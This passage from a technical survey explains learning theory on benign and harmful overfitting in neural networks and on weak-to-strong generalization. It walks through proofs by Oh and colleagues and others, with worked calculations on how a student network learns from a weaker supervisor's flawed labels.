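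The proof starts from a known result about networks trained with the logistic loss. Once such a network fits all its labels, further training with very small steps turns its weight vector towards a solution of the first-order conditions, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, for a minimisation problem. The problem is to find the shortest weight vector for which the output on every training example has the same sign as its label and a magnitude of at least 1.

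For large n, any network that satisfies these conditions has an error against true labels between c·p⁵ and C·√p, where c and C are constants. The lower bound holds because there are about p⁵n runs of five consecutive flipped points, and the network must be negative on at least one of the gaps inside each run. The upper bound uses classical capacity theory. Labels change sign only about pn times along the line, which limits how flexible the fitted network can be.

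At p = 0.15 these bounds are far apart, since p⁵ is 0.00008 and √p is 0.39. But Kornowski and colleagues show that the error is proportional to p if the network reaches an actual local minimum of the problem. In that case, the output near an isolated flipped point runs in a straight line from −1 to +1, as in the calculation above. Neither result depends on the width of the network, provided it is wide enough to fit the labels.

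### From tempered to benign

Overfitting is benign on the same task in high dimension, with inputs uniform on a sphere. If d is at least of order n² (with logarithmic factors), p is below some constant, and the weight vector is close to the shortest possible, the error against true labels falls exponentially as d grows.

These data contain no signal vector, so the network has to get its default answer from its biases. Fitting each of the (1 − p)n correct labels separately would require a squared weight length proportional to (1 − p)n. A positive default with a separate correction for each flipped label requires only about pn, so for small p the solution with the shortest weight vector has a positive default and is right on almost every new input. But a two-neuron network without biases that fits even one flipped label is wrong on at least half of all new inputs, however high the dimension.

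Kornowski and colleagues also trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 and 2,000 such examples, at flip rates from 5 to 50 per cent. Every network fitted all its labels. When d was small compared with n, the error was roughly proportional to the flip rate. It fell gradually towards zero as d increased, but at flip rates near one half it stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions tested. Overfitting was benign under wider conditions than the theorem covers. Using 50 or 3,000 neurons, or adding a third layer, made little difference. The proofs do not cover any fixed dimension above one, or dimensions that grow more slowly than n².

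### Lowering the requirement from n² to n

In *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024) assume only that d grows in proportion to n. As in Frei and colleagues' data, each input is the sum of a signal vector and a noise vector, and here the input has a length of about 1. The network uses the leaky ReLU, with slope α for negative values, and trains on the hinge loss max{0, 1 − y·f(x)}, which is zero when the output has the same sign as the label and a size of at least 1.

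Earlier proofs bound the overlap between every pair of noise vectors. Karhadkar and colleagues instead bound how far any weighted combination of them can stretch or shrink, so they only need d to exceed n by a constant factor. If k labels are flipped, k is a small enough share of n, and the squared length of the signal is at least a constant divided by k, the network fits every label and its error against true labels is at most exp(−C·α²·d/k). When k is not too small, they also prove that this error is at least exp(−C′·d/(αk)).

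The lower bound comes from the noise a network must memorise to fit flipped labels. Let S be the signal's effect on the output. On each flipped example, the memorised noise must push the output the other way by more than S. Doing this for k nearly independent examples requires a noise component of length about √k·S in the weights. The inner product of this component with a new noise vector is about 1/√d of that length, so it disturbs the output by at least about √(k/d)·S. The signal's effect is therefore at most about √(d/k) times the disturbance, however strong the signal is.

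If random noise flips a fixed share p of the n labels, the number of flipped labels is k = pn. With dimension d = 10n, the ratio d/k is 10/p for every n, so by the lower bound the error stays above a fixed positive level. A dimension proportional to n can make the error small, but the error approaches zero only if d grows faster than k.

The theorem covers stronger signals than the equal-speed argument for randomly flipped labels could. Its condition on the signal makes n·SNR² at least of order n/k, which is large when few labels are flipped and so exceeds the upper end of the range that argument gave for benign overfitting. With a much weaker signal, whose squared length is below a multiple of α³/d, the network still fits all its labels but errs on at least one eighth of new inputs.

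The proof requires that a linear boundary can reproduce all the training labels, including the flipped ones. This is guaranteed for arbitrary labels only if the dimension d is at least about n, the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many training images as numbers per image, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though it comes much closer to meeting this condition than the n² condition.

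### Smooth functions in a fixed dimension

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* covers the opposite case, in which the input dimension d stays fixed while the number of training examples n grows without limit. Its theorem applies to functions in general, not just those a network computes. Labels are numbers with random errors, and the loss is zero only if the prediction equals the label.

A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function together with its derivatives up to some order r, averaged with an exponent q. A function with steep slopes or sharp bends has a large norm. The theorem requires r to lie between d/q and 1.5·d/q. It covers every function that fits the training data exactly and whose norm is at most A times the smallest norm that permits such a fit. For large enough n, with high probability, all these functions have an expected loss that exceeds the best possible by at least

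C·A^(−qd/(rq − d)),

where C does not depend on n. For d = 3, q = 2 and r = 2, the bound is C/A⁶.

To formalise the geometric argument, the proof constructs one exact fit by placing a separate smooth bump on each of the n training points in d dimensions. The norm of this fit is an upper bound on the smallest norm of any exact fit. A fixed share of the training points have labels well away from the best prediction and lie at a distance of at least order n^(−1/d) from all other training points. An exact fit whose norm is within the bound cannot return to the best prediction very close to such a point, so it is wrong on a ball around the point with volume proportional to 1/n. The number of these balls is proportional to n, so their total volume doesn't shrink as n grows.

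Earlier proofs of this kind mostly concerned exact norm minimisers with exponent q = 2. This one allows other exponents and any solution whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum. It doesn't cover classification losses or show that gradient descent on a network finds a function with a nearly minimal Sobolev norm. The size of C is unknown. Since the rough estimate contains a factor of 2^(−d), the guaranteed harm could be negligible even in a moderate dimension.

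### Benign overfitting with narrow spikes

The theorem does not cover functions with a much larger norm, and some of these overfit benignly in a fixed dimension. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, study a rule that classifies a new input by a vote among all training examples, each weighted by 1/distance^β. The weight becomes infinite at a training point, so the rule reproduces every training label for any β.

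The i-th nearest example lies at a distance roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so its vote has a weight of about i^(−β/d). For β = 2d, the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The votes after the first add up to 0.64, so the nearest label always decides the prediction and overfitting is tempered. For β = d, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit as data are added. The correct majority eventually outweighs a flipped neighbour almost everywhere, so overfitting is benign, as Devroye and colleagues proved in 1998. Barzilai and colleagues prove that overfitting is tempered for every β above d. When β is below d, distant examples have too much influence, and for some targets the error stays above a constant however few labels are flipped.

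Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) show in *Mind the spikes* that, for regression in a fixed dimension, benign overfitting is possible if and only if the fitted function has large enough derivatives. Such a function can follow the smooth trend and depart from it only in a very narrow spike at each training point.

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, obtain this behaviour from an ordinary two-layer ReLU network by choosing its starting weights. Inputs are uniform on a sphere of fixed dimension. A few neurons respond to large parts of the sphere and learn the trend. Nearly all the others are initially active only on a tiny cap, far smaller than the spacing between examples, and during training they fit the remaining error. With probability approaching 1, the network converges to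 an exact fit whose excess error goes to zero as the number of examples n grows.

In a three-dimensional calculation of the infinitely wide limit, the excess error fell from 14 per cent of the noise variance at 250 examples to 0.6 per cent at 4,000, where the caps had a radius of 0.000013. This refutes any general claim that trained ReLU networks can't overfit benignly in low dimension. But the starting weights depend on n and are nothing like standard ones. Park and colleagues leave open whether training can develop such local neurons by itself.

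### Corrupted labels in a randomly chosen network

*Deep lifts* draws the weights of a network of width W and depth D uniformly at random from all settings that fit the training labels, instead of using gradient descent. It assumes that a smaller network, of width w, computes the true labels. Many settings of the large network then reproduce the small one, because most of the surplus weights can take any value once the surplus neurons are switched off. To fit m corrupted labels, the proof adds a component to the small network that produces a narrow bump in the output at each corrupted example. Enough settings of the large network reproduce this combined network to outweigh those that fit the training labels but predict badly.

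Leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the small network's depth, the probability of missing the truth by more than a set tolerance is at most of order

W(wD + m)/n.

If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, then m = εn and the second term is W·ε, which more data cannot reduce. With a suitable depth, the whole bound is of order W·ε.

The paper describes this floor as tempered overfitting, but the floor is in an upper bound, so the actual error could be lower. The one-dimensional theorem of Kornowski and colleagues bounds the error from both sides. The paper's bound is also weak for wide networks. At a width of 100, it already guarantees nothing when 1 per cent of labels are corrupted. The bound holds for particular dataset sizes n, at which the expected number of corrupted labels, εn, is a constant independent of ε. If n keeps growing, the guarantee eventually weakens in proportion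 to log n.

The general theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the corrupted labels, so it also applies to a supervisor's mistakes. But the bound W·ε is never smaller than ε, the supervisor's own error rate, so it cannot show that a student outperforms its supervisor.

### Which dimension counts

Critics of the high-dimensional proofs object that real data vary in far fewer ways than their number of coordinates suggests. If photographs effectively occupy a few dozen dimensions, the fixed-dimension theorems describe them better than the theorems with d above n². *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* calls fixed-dimension data "often more realistic", but does not measure the dimension of any dataset. Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in image networks, which is consistent with the objection but doesn't show that low dimension is the cause.

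One reply is that the relevant dimension is the number of features a network computes from its input, which can be far larger than the number of pixels. Bartlett and colleagues' linear theorem gives this some support, because its directions can be features of any kind. But having many features can't be enough to make memorising wrong labels harmless. Kernel methods fit linear models to a fixed and often infinite set of features, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) lists several proofs that they predict poorly when they fit noisy data exactly and the input dimension is fixed. One covers the kernel that describes a very wide two-layer ReLU network. On one-dimensional data, this kernel's exact fit is approximately a straight line between neighbouring points, so its error is close to the 0.15 in the first calculation.

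The features in that case change smoothly with the input, so two neighbouring inputs have nearly parallel feature vectors, however many features there are. The reply works only if a network gives even close neighbours nearly perpendicular feature vectors, as the tiny caps of Park and colleagues do by design. Without evidence that ordinary training produces such features, the reply shows only that low-dimensional inputs do not rule out benign overfitting.

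## Proofs for labels written by a weaker network

Unlike the theorems so far, the one Oh and colleagues prove covers a supervisor that is right only half the time on its hard cases. It again applies to data whose dimension is far larger than the number of examples.

### Three types of example

Every input now consists of three patches in random order. Two hold signals and the other holds a noise vector ξ. Each class y has an easy signal μ_y and a hard signal ν_y, and all four signal vectors are perpendicular to one another. The easy signals have length ‖μ‖ and the hard ones have length ‖ν‖. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and has no component along any signal.

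| Type of example | Share of the data | The two signal patches |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | p_e | μ_y and μ_y |
| Both-signal | p_b | μ_y and either ν_y or −ν_y |
| Hard-only | p_h | ν_y or −ν_y in each patch |

An easy signal always has the same sign. A hard signal is equally likely to have a plus or minus sign, and the two patches of a hard-only example can have the same sign or opposite signs. The class therefore depends on which line a hard patch lies along, not on which way it points. Similarly, an input and its negative shared a label in the XOR data. A hard signal can be just as long as an easy one, but it is hard because its sign varies, so a linear network cannot use it to predict the class.

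### Why the supervisor has to guess

The supervisor is a convolutional network without the ReLU function. It has one weight vector w, multiplies it with each patch and adds up the results:

f(X) = ⟨w, x₁⟩ + ⟨w, x₂⟩ + ⟨w, x₃⟩.

Reversing the sign of all three patches in a hard-only example gives another example with the same true label, because ν_y and −ν_y belong to the same class. The new example is exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the supervisor's output changes sign, so it labels one of the two correctly and the other incorrectly. All hard-only data can be paired this way, so the supervisor errs on exactly half of them, whatever its weights are and however much data it was trained on. Its overall error is therefore at least p_h/2.

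Gradient descent gets the supervisor close to that limit. Oh and colleagues prove that after training on n′ true labels, its error on new easy-only and both-signal examples is at most

exp(−n′(2p_e + p_b)²‖μ‖⁴/(C₁σ⁴d)),

where C₁ is a constant and 2p_e + p_b is the average number of easy patches in an example. Their conditions make this term vanish, which leaves a total error of about p_h/2. In both-signal examples the hard patch does little damage, because copies of ν_y and −ν_y push the weights in opposite directions during training and largely cancel. The proof shows that the weight on an easy signal ends up at least twice as large as the weight on a hard one, so the easy patch determines the answer.

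The supervisor also fits every one of its own training labels, and it can fit those of hard-only examples only by memorising their noise vectors. On a new hard-only example whose two signals have opposite signs, the signals cancel and the output is just ⟨w, ξ⟩, so the memorised noise determines the label. These pseudo-labels are therefore a fixed function of the input rather than random, and a student with enough data could in principle learn that function. The proof for the student still holds because it never assumes that labels and noise are independent. It uses only the number of right and wrong labels attached to each signal and the fact that noise vectors in high dimension are nearly perpendicular.

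### A student without errors exists

The student is the two-layer ReLU network of the earlier proofs, applied to three patches instead of two. Two filters per class are enough for it to classify every input correctly:

μ_y + ν_y and μ_y − ν_y.

On a patch ν_y, the first filter gives ‖ν‖² and the second gives −‖ν‖², which the ReLU sets to zero. On a patch −ν_y, the two outputs are swapped. After the ReLU they sum to ‖ν‖² in both cases, so the sum doesn't depend on the sign of the hard signal. An easy patch μ_y activates both filters and contributes 2‖μ‖². The noise and the filters of the other class contribute nothing, since all these vectors are perpendicular.

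Omitting the averaging factor 1/m, the output on the side of the true label is 4‖μ‖² for an easy-only example, 2‖μ‖² + ‖ν‖² for a both-signal example, and 2‖ν‖² for a hard-only example. All three are positive, so the architecture can represent a classifier with zero error. Whether gradient descent finds a similar classifier from a supervisor's labels depends on six conditions.

### What the conditions are for

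Oh and colleagues number their conditions C1 to C6. C is a large unspecified constant, and T is the largest number of training steps the theorem allows.

- **C1** makes the dimension d very large, so that different noise vectors hardly overlap. As stated, it requires d to exceed the square of the number of examples only for the supervisor, but a bound in the proof needs the same for the student.
- **C2** makes both training sets large enough for each type of example to occur in roughly its expected share. It also gives the student enough filters for about half of them to respond positively to any given signal or noise vector at the start.
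- **C3** keeps the student's starting weights so small that they hardly affect the final network.
- **C4** keeps the step size small, so that training is stable.
- **C5** makes easy signals easier. It requires (2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖² to be at least C·p_b‖ν‖², and both training sets to be much larger than σ⁴d/((2p_e + p_b)²‖μ‖⁴), which guarantees that both networks learn the easy signals.
- **C6** ensures that there are enough both-signal examples. Their share p_b must be at least C·p_h, and also at least C·(σ‖μ‖/‖ν‖²)·√(log T).

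The theorem also assumes the data-scarce regime, in which memorised noise accounts for most of the output on training examples. For the student's n examples this means

n ≤ σ²d/(C(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖² log T),

and the same limit applies to the supervisor's training set. It corresponds to the upper end of the window for benign overfitting with random flips, where n·SNR² reaches 1.

### The theorem

Under these conditions, with high probability, the student's training loss falls below any chosen ε in a number of steps proportional to nm/(ηεσ²d), where η is the step size and m the number of filters per class. It then stays there for as long as the theorem allows training to continue. If ε is below 0.69/n, the student reproduces every pseudo-label, right or wrong. Its error against the true labels depends on the both-signal share and the length of the hard signal:

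- If n·p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d) is at least a constant C₂, the error is at most (p_e + p_b)·exp(−n(2p_e + p_b)²‖μ‖⁴/(C₃σ⁴d)) + p_h·exp(−n·p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(C₃σ⁴d)).
- If n·p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d) is at most a smaller constant C₄, the error is at least 0.12·p_h.

Oh and colleagues call the first case benign overfitting and the second harmful overfitting. The first term of the upper bound covers inputs with an easy signal, and the second covers hard-only inputs. C5 already controls the first term, so whether overfitting is benign or harmful depends on the second.

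For labels flipped by chance, the corresponding quantity was n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d). With a supervisor, the hard signal ν replaces μ, and the quantity gains a factor of p_b². Neither threshold contains the rate of wrong labels, which is p for chance flips and about p_h/2 for the supervisor. Both theorems limit the wrong labels through a separate condition.

### Where the factor p_b² comes from

Each hard signal appears with two signs, and the ReLU lets the student learn both. A filter that starts with a slightly positive response to ν_y is active only on patches with a plus sign, so training makes it grow towards ν_y. A filter that starts with a slightly negative response is active only on −ν_y and grows towards −ν_y. With random starting weights, about half of each class's filters grow in each direction. The supervisor has a single weight vector, in which the updates towards ν_y and −ν_y cancel.

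The size of the threshold follows from the same rough calculation as for chance flips. Only both-signal examples give net evidence about the hard signal, and there are p_b·n of them. If ρ is the strength with which the student memorises each noise vector, the learned hard signal has a strength of about

p_b·n·(‖ν‖²/(σ²d))·ρ.

On a new input, the disturbance from memorised noise is about ρ·√(n/d). All n examples contribute to it, because the student memorises the noise in each one, including those from which it learns nothing about the hard signal. Dividing the first quantity by this disturbance and squaring the result gives n·p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d).

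If the training set contained only the p_b·n both-signal examples, the result would be n·p_b‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d). The actual result has a second factor of p_b because the network also memorises the other examples.

### Counting right and wrong labels

In the earlier example with 1,000 examples, p_e = 0.4 and p_b = p_h = 0.3, all examples have nearly equal influence on the weights at the start of training. The right labels on about 150 hard-only examples therefore cancel the wrong labels on the other 150, and the network learns the hard signal from the 300 examples that contain both signals.

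Counting the patches makes the disadvantage of getting labels from a supervisor clearer. Each hard-only example has two hard patches and each both-signal example has one, so there are 900 hard patches in total. The next table compares three sources of labels. Its last column applies the rough calculation to the worked example for chance flips (σ = 1, d = 1,000,000 and a squared signal length of 100), with all constants set to 1. These numbers don't come from any paper.

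| Source of the labels | Hard patches with a right label | Hard patches with a wrong label | Surplus | Examples needed to learn the hard signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 900 | 0 | 900 | about 120 |
| True labels with 15% flipped by chance | 765 | 135 | 630 | about 250 |
| Supervisor | 600 | 300 | 300 | about 1,100 |

Random flips and the supervisor each produce 150 wrong labels per 1,000 examples, but the student needs more than four times as many examples to overcome the supervisor's errors. The gap widens if examples with both signals are rarer. If there were no such examples, random flips at 15 per cent would still leave 420 more right labels than wrong ones, while the supervisor's labels would leave no surplus.

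The calculation depends on the supervisor being wrong exactly half the time on hard-only data, which follows from the symmetry of this data model. A supervisor that followed a misleading rule on hard cases could be wrong more often than right, and its hard-only labels would then reduce the surplus of correct labels. With the shares above, the surplus would disappear if the supervisor were wrong on 75 per cent of hard-only examples, because the 450 wrong labels would offset the 150 right ones in that group and the 300 right ones in the both-signal examples. Real models and human annotators can make systematic mistakes of this kind, which the theorem does not cover.

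### What the proof needs instead of cancellation

The proof relies on C6, which makes examples with both signals so much more common than examples with only the hard signal that the wrong labels on hard signals hardly matter. The proof does not use cancellation, although cancellation explains the start of training well.

One reason is that right and wrong labels may not keep equal influence, since the factors gᵢ are larger for examples the student fits poorly. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones on hard patches by a ratio of 1 + p_b/p_h, which is 2 when the two shares are equal. In that case, the student stops learning the hard signal if the factors of the wrongly labelled examples become more than twice as large as those of the others. In the data-scarce regime, the ratio between factors stays bounded for the same reason as in the theorem for chance flips, but the proof only shows that it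 stays below 12¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, rather than below 2.

The other reason is that the supervisor's guesses are right half the time only on average over all hard-only data. If its weights happen to lean slightly towards ν₊₁, it correctly labels more than half of the examples with two copies of ν₊₁ and less than half of those with two copies of −ν₊₁. The filters that learn −ν₊₁ are then trained on more wrong labels than the simple count suggests.

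C6 removes both problems, but read literally, with the constants in the proof, it would require more than 10¹⁷ both-signal examples for every hard-only one, which no dataset could satisfy. The bound is this large because the proof rounds generously, so it is a poor guide to how unequal the factors really become. Still, C6 restricts the theorem to a limit in which hard-only examples are rare. The case p_b = p_h = 0.3 lies outside that limit, and only the counting argument and the simulations support the claim that the student also learns the hard signal there.

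### What happens when both-signal examples are rare

Suppose hard-only examples stay at 30 per cent while easy-only examples gradually replace the both-signal ones. The student then needs more data to learn the hard signal, in proportion to 1/p_b². The upper end of the data-scarce regime barely moves, since it depends on the easy signals. In the worked example, with easy and hard signals of the same length, the rough numbers are:

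| Share of both-signal examples | Surplus of right labels on hard patches, per 1,000 examples | Examples needed to learn the hard signal | Upper end of the data-scarce regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 1,100 | 9,100 |
| 15% | 150 | 4,400 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 | 7,700 |
| 3% | 30 | 111,000 | 7,300 |

With a share of 30 per cent, benign overfitting is possible between about 1,100 and 9,100 examples. The range is much narrower at 15 per cent and disappears at about 11 per cent. Below that share, the data-scarce regime ends before the student has seen enough both-signal examples. With still more data, the student can learn the hard signal faster than it memorises noise, but Oh and colleagues prove good results in that regime only for a student whose training stops early.

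The second half of C6 prevents the range from closing. Benign overfitting requires n to be at least C₂σ⁴d/(p_b²‖ν‖⁴), while the data-scarce regime requires it to be at most σ²d/(C(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖² log T). Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives

p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(C·C₂·(2p_e + p_b)·σ²‖μ‖² log T).

C6 requires p_b to be at least C·(σ‖μ‖/‖ν‖²)·√(log T). Squaring both sides gives p_b²‖ν‖⁴ ≥ C²σ²‖μ‖² log T, so the quotient is at least C/(C₂(2p_e + p_b)). Since 2p_e + p_b can't exceed 2, the quotient is larger than 1 whenever C is more than twice C₂. Under the theorem's conditions, there is therefore always a range of dataset sizes with benign overfitting. C6 also implies that a longer easy signal makes benign overfitting harder in this regime. A longer easy signal helps the supervisor, but it ends the data-scarce regime sooner, so the student needs a larger share of both-signal examples.

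### How harmful is harmful overfitting?

Oh and colleagues describe the case below the threshold as a failure of weak-to-strong generalization. Their theorem doesn't quite establish this, because its lower bound on the student's error, 0.12·p_h, is below the supervisor's error of about 0.5·p_h. With p_h = 0.3, the bound is 0.036 and the supervisor's error is about 0.15. A student with an error of 0.05 would satisfy the bound for harmful overfitting but make only about a third as many mistakes as its supervisor.

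The number 0.12, like the 0.1 in the theorem for chance flips, is a by-product of the proof. The same kind of argument shows that memorised noise outweighs the hard signals on at least 24 per cent of hard-only inputs, and produces the wrong label on half of those. The error on hard-only inputs is therefore at least 12 per cent, but it could be much higher.

However, the student's error can't be much higher than the supervisor's. The theorem doesn't include this bound, but steps in its proof imply it. On a hard-only input, the student's response to the noise patch is unrelated to the true label, so it pushes the output in the wrong direction half the time. The learned hard signal always pushes in the right direction, even if only weakly. The student is therefore wrong on at most half of hard-only inputs, and C5 ensures that it makes almost no mistakes on the others. Below the threshold, its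 error lies between 0.12·p_h and about 0.5·p_h.

The rough calculation suggests the improvement is gradual. With 500 examples and a both-signal share of 30 per cent, the worked example is at less than half the threshold. The student would err on about a quarter of hard-only inputs and about 8 per cent of all inputs, compared with 15 per cent of all inputs for the supervisor. With far fewer both-signal examples, the student's error would approach the supervisor's. Oh and colleagues saw something close to this in their smallest simulation. The theorem is consistent with this result but does not imply it.

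So "harmful" here means that the student's error stays away from zero, even though its architecture could reach zero. The student need not be worse than the supervisor, and fitting wrong labels is not always the cause of the error. With 100 examples, the student in the worked example would have too little data to learn the hard signal even from true labels. The supervisor's labels are the obstacle only between about 120 and 1,100 examples.

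### Theories that start from the data

Two earlier frameworks explain weak-to-strong generalization through properties of the data, without following a network's training. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) distinguish "pseudolabel correction", where the student is more accurate than its training labels, from "coverage expansion", where it also does well on kinds of input that had no labels. They point out that most earlier theory explained neither effect, because it either studied how to combine several weak rules into one label or treated the resulting mistakes as ordinary label noise.

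Lang and colleagues' main assumption, called expansion, is that "bad" points (those with a wrong label or none) have many "good" neighbours with correct labels. If a student tends to give neighbouring inputs the same answer, it can't easily reproduce an isolated wrong label without also getting the neighbours wrong, so the best fit to the pseudo-labels corrects the mistake. Lang and colleagues also tried to check experimentally whether real data satisfy the assumption. Oh and colleagues summarise the framework as establishing weak-to-strong generalization when the student can't fit the supervisor's mistakes.

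In the data-scarce regime, the student fits all of the supervisor's mistakes in the training set and can still become nearly perfect on new inputs. Good generalization therefore does not require the student to be unable to fit those mistakes. The student stores each wrong label in the noise vector of one example, where it has almost no effect on other inputs. Its behavior on new inputs is closer to what Lang and colleagues describe, whose expansion condition applies to the whole population of inputs. A benignly overfitted student does not learn the rule that produced the supervisor's mistakes, so it disagrees with the supervisor on nearly all the new inputs that the supervisor gets wrong, about p_h/2 of the total.

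The idea of neighbours applies less well here. The noise vectors are usually much longer than the signals, so all pairs of training examples are about equally far apart, and a wrongly labelled hard-only example has no close neighbours. Its only connection to correctly labelled both-signal examples is the hard signal they share, and only a network that has learned this signal can detect the connection.

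Coverage expansion does have a direct counterpart. If the supervisor left hard-only examples unlabelled, the student could still learn the hard signal from the both-signal examples and classify new hard-only inputs correctly. It would also learn slightly faster. By the rough calculation, it would need a pool of about 780 examples instead of 1,100, because it would no longer memorise the noise in examples with uninformative labels.

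The idea that both-signal data drives this effect comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), which builds on a framework by Lang and colleagues. Shin, Cooper and Sala call such examples "easy-hard overlaps". A weak model labels them correctly by using the easy pattern, and a strong model trained on those labels learns the hard pattern and can then handle inputs that contain only that pattern. Oh and colleagues use the same mechanism, and C6 is their version of the requirement that overlaps be common enough. They add a proof that gradient descent on a particular network produces the effect, and a formula for how much data it takes.

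Shin and colleagues also propose algorithms that identify overlap examples and choose which data sources to draw on when the data budget is limited. The possible benefit can be estimated from the factor p_b². If someone could select only the both-signal examples for training the student, the worked example would need about 100 of them, from a pool of about 330 instead of 1,100. With a both-signal share of 3 per cent, the pool would shrink from 111,000 to about 3,300. These savings assume perfect selection, which is difficult because the supervisor cannot recognise the hard signal. The model also has only two levels of difficulty. Shin and colleagues expect the mechanism in realistic data to be more complex, and leave overlaps between several levels to further work.

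## Proofs about stopping training early

The data-scarce regime ends when the student starts to learn signals faster than it memorises input noise, which happens at roughly 9,100 training inputs in the worked example. For much larger training sets, Oh and colleagues prove that early in training the student becomes nearly perfect on new inputs while its predictions still disagree with every wrong pseudo-label in its training set. The guarantee covers only that point in training, and in simulations accuracy often falls afterwards.

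### The data-abundant theorem

The theorem keeps conditions C1 to C6 and replaces the upper limit on the number of examples with a lower one:

n ≥ Cσ²d·log T/(p_b‖ν‖²).

Only the student needs this much data. True labels are expensive, so the supervisor may still come from a small training set, provided it is nearly always right on inputs with an easy signal. With high probability, there is then a stopping time, at most of order m/(η(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖²) steps, at which two things hold:

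- The student predicts the true label of every training example. It therefore reproduces all the correct pseudo-labels and none of the wrong ones.
- Its error on new inputs obeys the same upper bound as in the case of benign overfitting, apart from the constant.

The worked example (σ = 1, d = 1,000,000, squared signal lengths of 100 and a both-signal share of 30 per cent) needs about 33,000 examples when constants and logarithms are set to 1. The quantity n·p_b²‖ν‖⁴/(σ⁴d) is then 30, far above the threshold for learning the hard signal. Neither theorem applies between 9,100 and 33,000 examples. This gap always exists because C5 requires easy signals to be much easier than hard ones.

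### Why the signals come first

A rough calculation explains both the stopping time and the condition on n. Early in training all the factors gᵢ are near 0.5, so every part of a filter grows at a steady rate. Let s = ηT/m after T steps. Leaving out constant factors, the filters have by then learned

- the easy signals to a strength of s·(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖²,
- the hard signals to a strength of s·p_b‖ν‖², since right and wrong labels on hard-only examples cancel,
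- the noise vector of any single training example to a strength of s·σ²d/n.

The first quantity reaches 1 at the theorem's stopping time. The second exceeds the third when n is greater than σ²d/(p_b‖ν‖²), which is the theorem's condition without its constants. So the condition requires the hard signal to grow faster than the memory of any one example.

In the worked example with 100,000 training examples, the three strengths at the stopping time are 1, 0.27 and 0.09. For a hard-only training example with a wrong pseudo-label, the memorised noise moves the output by 0.09 towards the wrong label, but each of the two hard patches moves it by 0.27 towards the true one, so the student predicts the true label despite being trained on the wrong one. On a new input, the memorised noise from all 100,000 examples together moves the output by only about 0.09 × √(n/d), or 0.03.

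"Abundant" is relative here, because C1 still requires the dimension to exceed the number of examples.

### Low test error without fitted labels

A benignly overfitted student and this early-stopped student can be equally accurate on new inputs, but they differ on the training set. If 15 per cent of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the overfitted student matches all of them, while the stopped student matches only the 85 per cent that are correct. Someone could therefore use the stopped student's outputs to correct the supervisor's mistakes. Its loss on each example also separates the correct pseudo-labels from the wrong ones, since the loss is below 0.69 when the output matches the pseudo-label and above 0.69 when it doesn't.

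A model can predict well on new inputs while fitting its training labels badly, even when no label is wrong. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study linear regression in which all inputs share one informative coordinate among many irrelevant ones. If the informative coordinate has a variance of 100 and there are 50,000 irrelevant ones, a predictor that fits every label exactly has a test error of about 0.25 with 500 training examples, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best linear combination of training examples reaches the same test error with about 15 examples. To give the informative coordinate enough weight, this combination has to overshoot the training labels so far that its training error is higher than that of always predicting zero.

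This effect differs from the one in the student's theorem. An overshooting prediction still has the right sign, so a classifier that used only the sign would make no training errors. Ranade and Sahai show that using a signal early can lead to a poor fit, whereas the stopped student fails to fit only the labels that are wrong.

### Why accuracy may fall later

In a simulation by Oh and colleagues with 20,000 examples, the student model reached nearly perfect test accuracy while its accuracy on the pseudo-labels was still close to the supervisor's 85 per cent. Further training raised its accuracy on the pseudo-labels and lowered it on the test set. They report that after the early phase, test accuracy often falls and then levels off near or below the supervisor's.

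In the data-scarce regime, the student fits correctly and wrongly labelled examples at similar speeds, which keeps the wrong ones from outweighing the correct ones. This protection seems to fail here. Once the student has learned the signals, the factors gᵢ are small for correctly labelled examples and large for hard-only examples with wrong pseudo-labels. The wrong labels can then affect the hard signal more than the correct ones do, and the student begins to forget what it has learned.

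The earlier set of 1,000 examples shows how this could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the output has reached 4 on both-signal examples, where most of it comes from the easy signal, and 1 towards the true label on hard-only examples.

| Hard patches | Number | Factor at the start | Push on the hard signal | Factor later | Push on the hard signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both-signal examples | 300 | 0.5 | +150 | 0.018 | +5 |
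| In hard-only examples, right label | 300 | 0.5 | +150 | 0.27 | +81 |
| In hard-only examples, wrong label | 300 | 0.5 | −150 | 0.73 | −219 |
| Total | 900 | | +150 | | −133 |

The student needs the both-signal examples to learn the hard signal, but they stop influencing training first because the easy signal alone is enough to fit them. The remaining hard-only examples have equal numbers of right and wrong labels, so the loss on them is lowest when the hard signal has no effect. If the network memorised nothing during this time, the opposing gradient contributions would balance only once the output on hard-only inputs had fallen below 0.1. The student would then be close to guessing on those inputs, which would explain an accuracy close to the supervisor's.

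Simulations support this intuition, but Oh and colleagues leave its proof as an open problem. The argument also leaves out memorisation. As the student memorises the wrong labels using the noise vectors, the loss on those examples falls and they contribute less to the gradient, which might allow the hard signal to recover.

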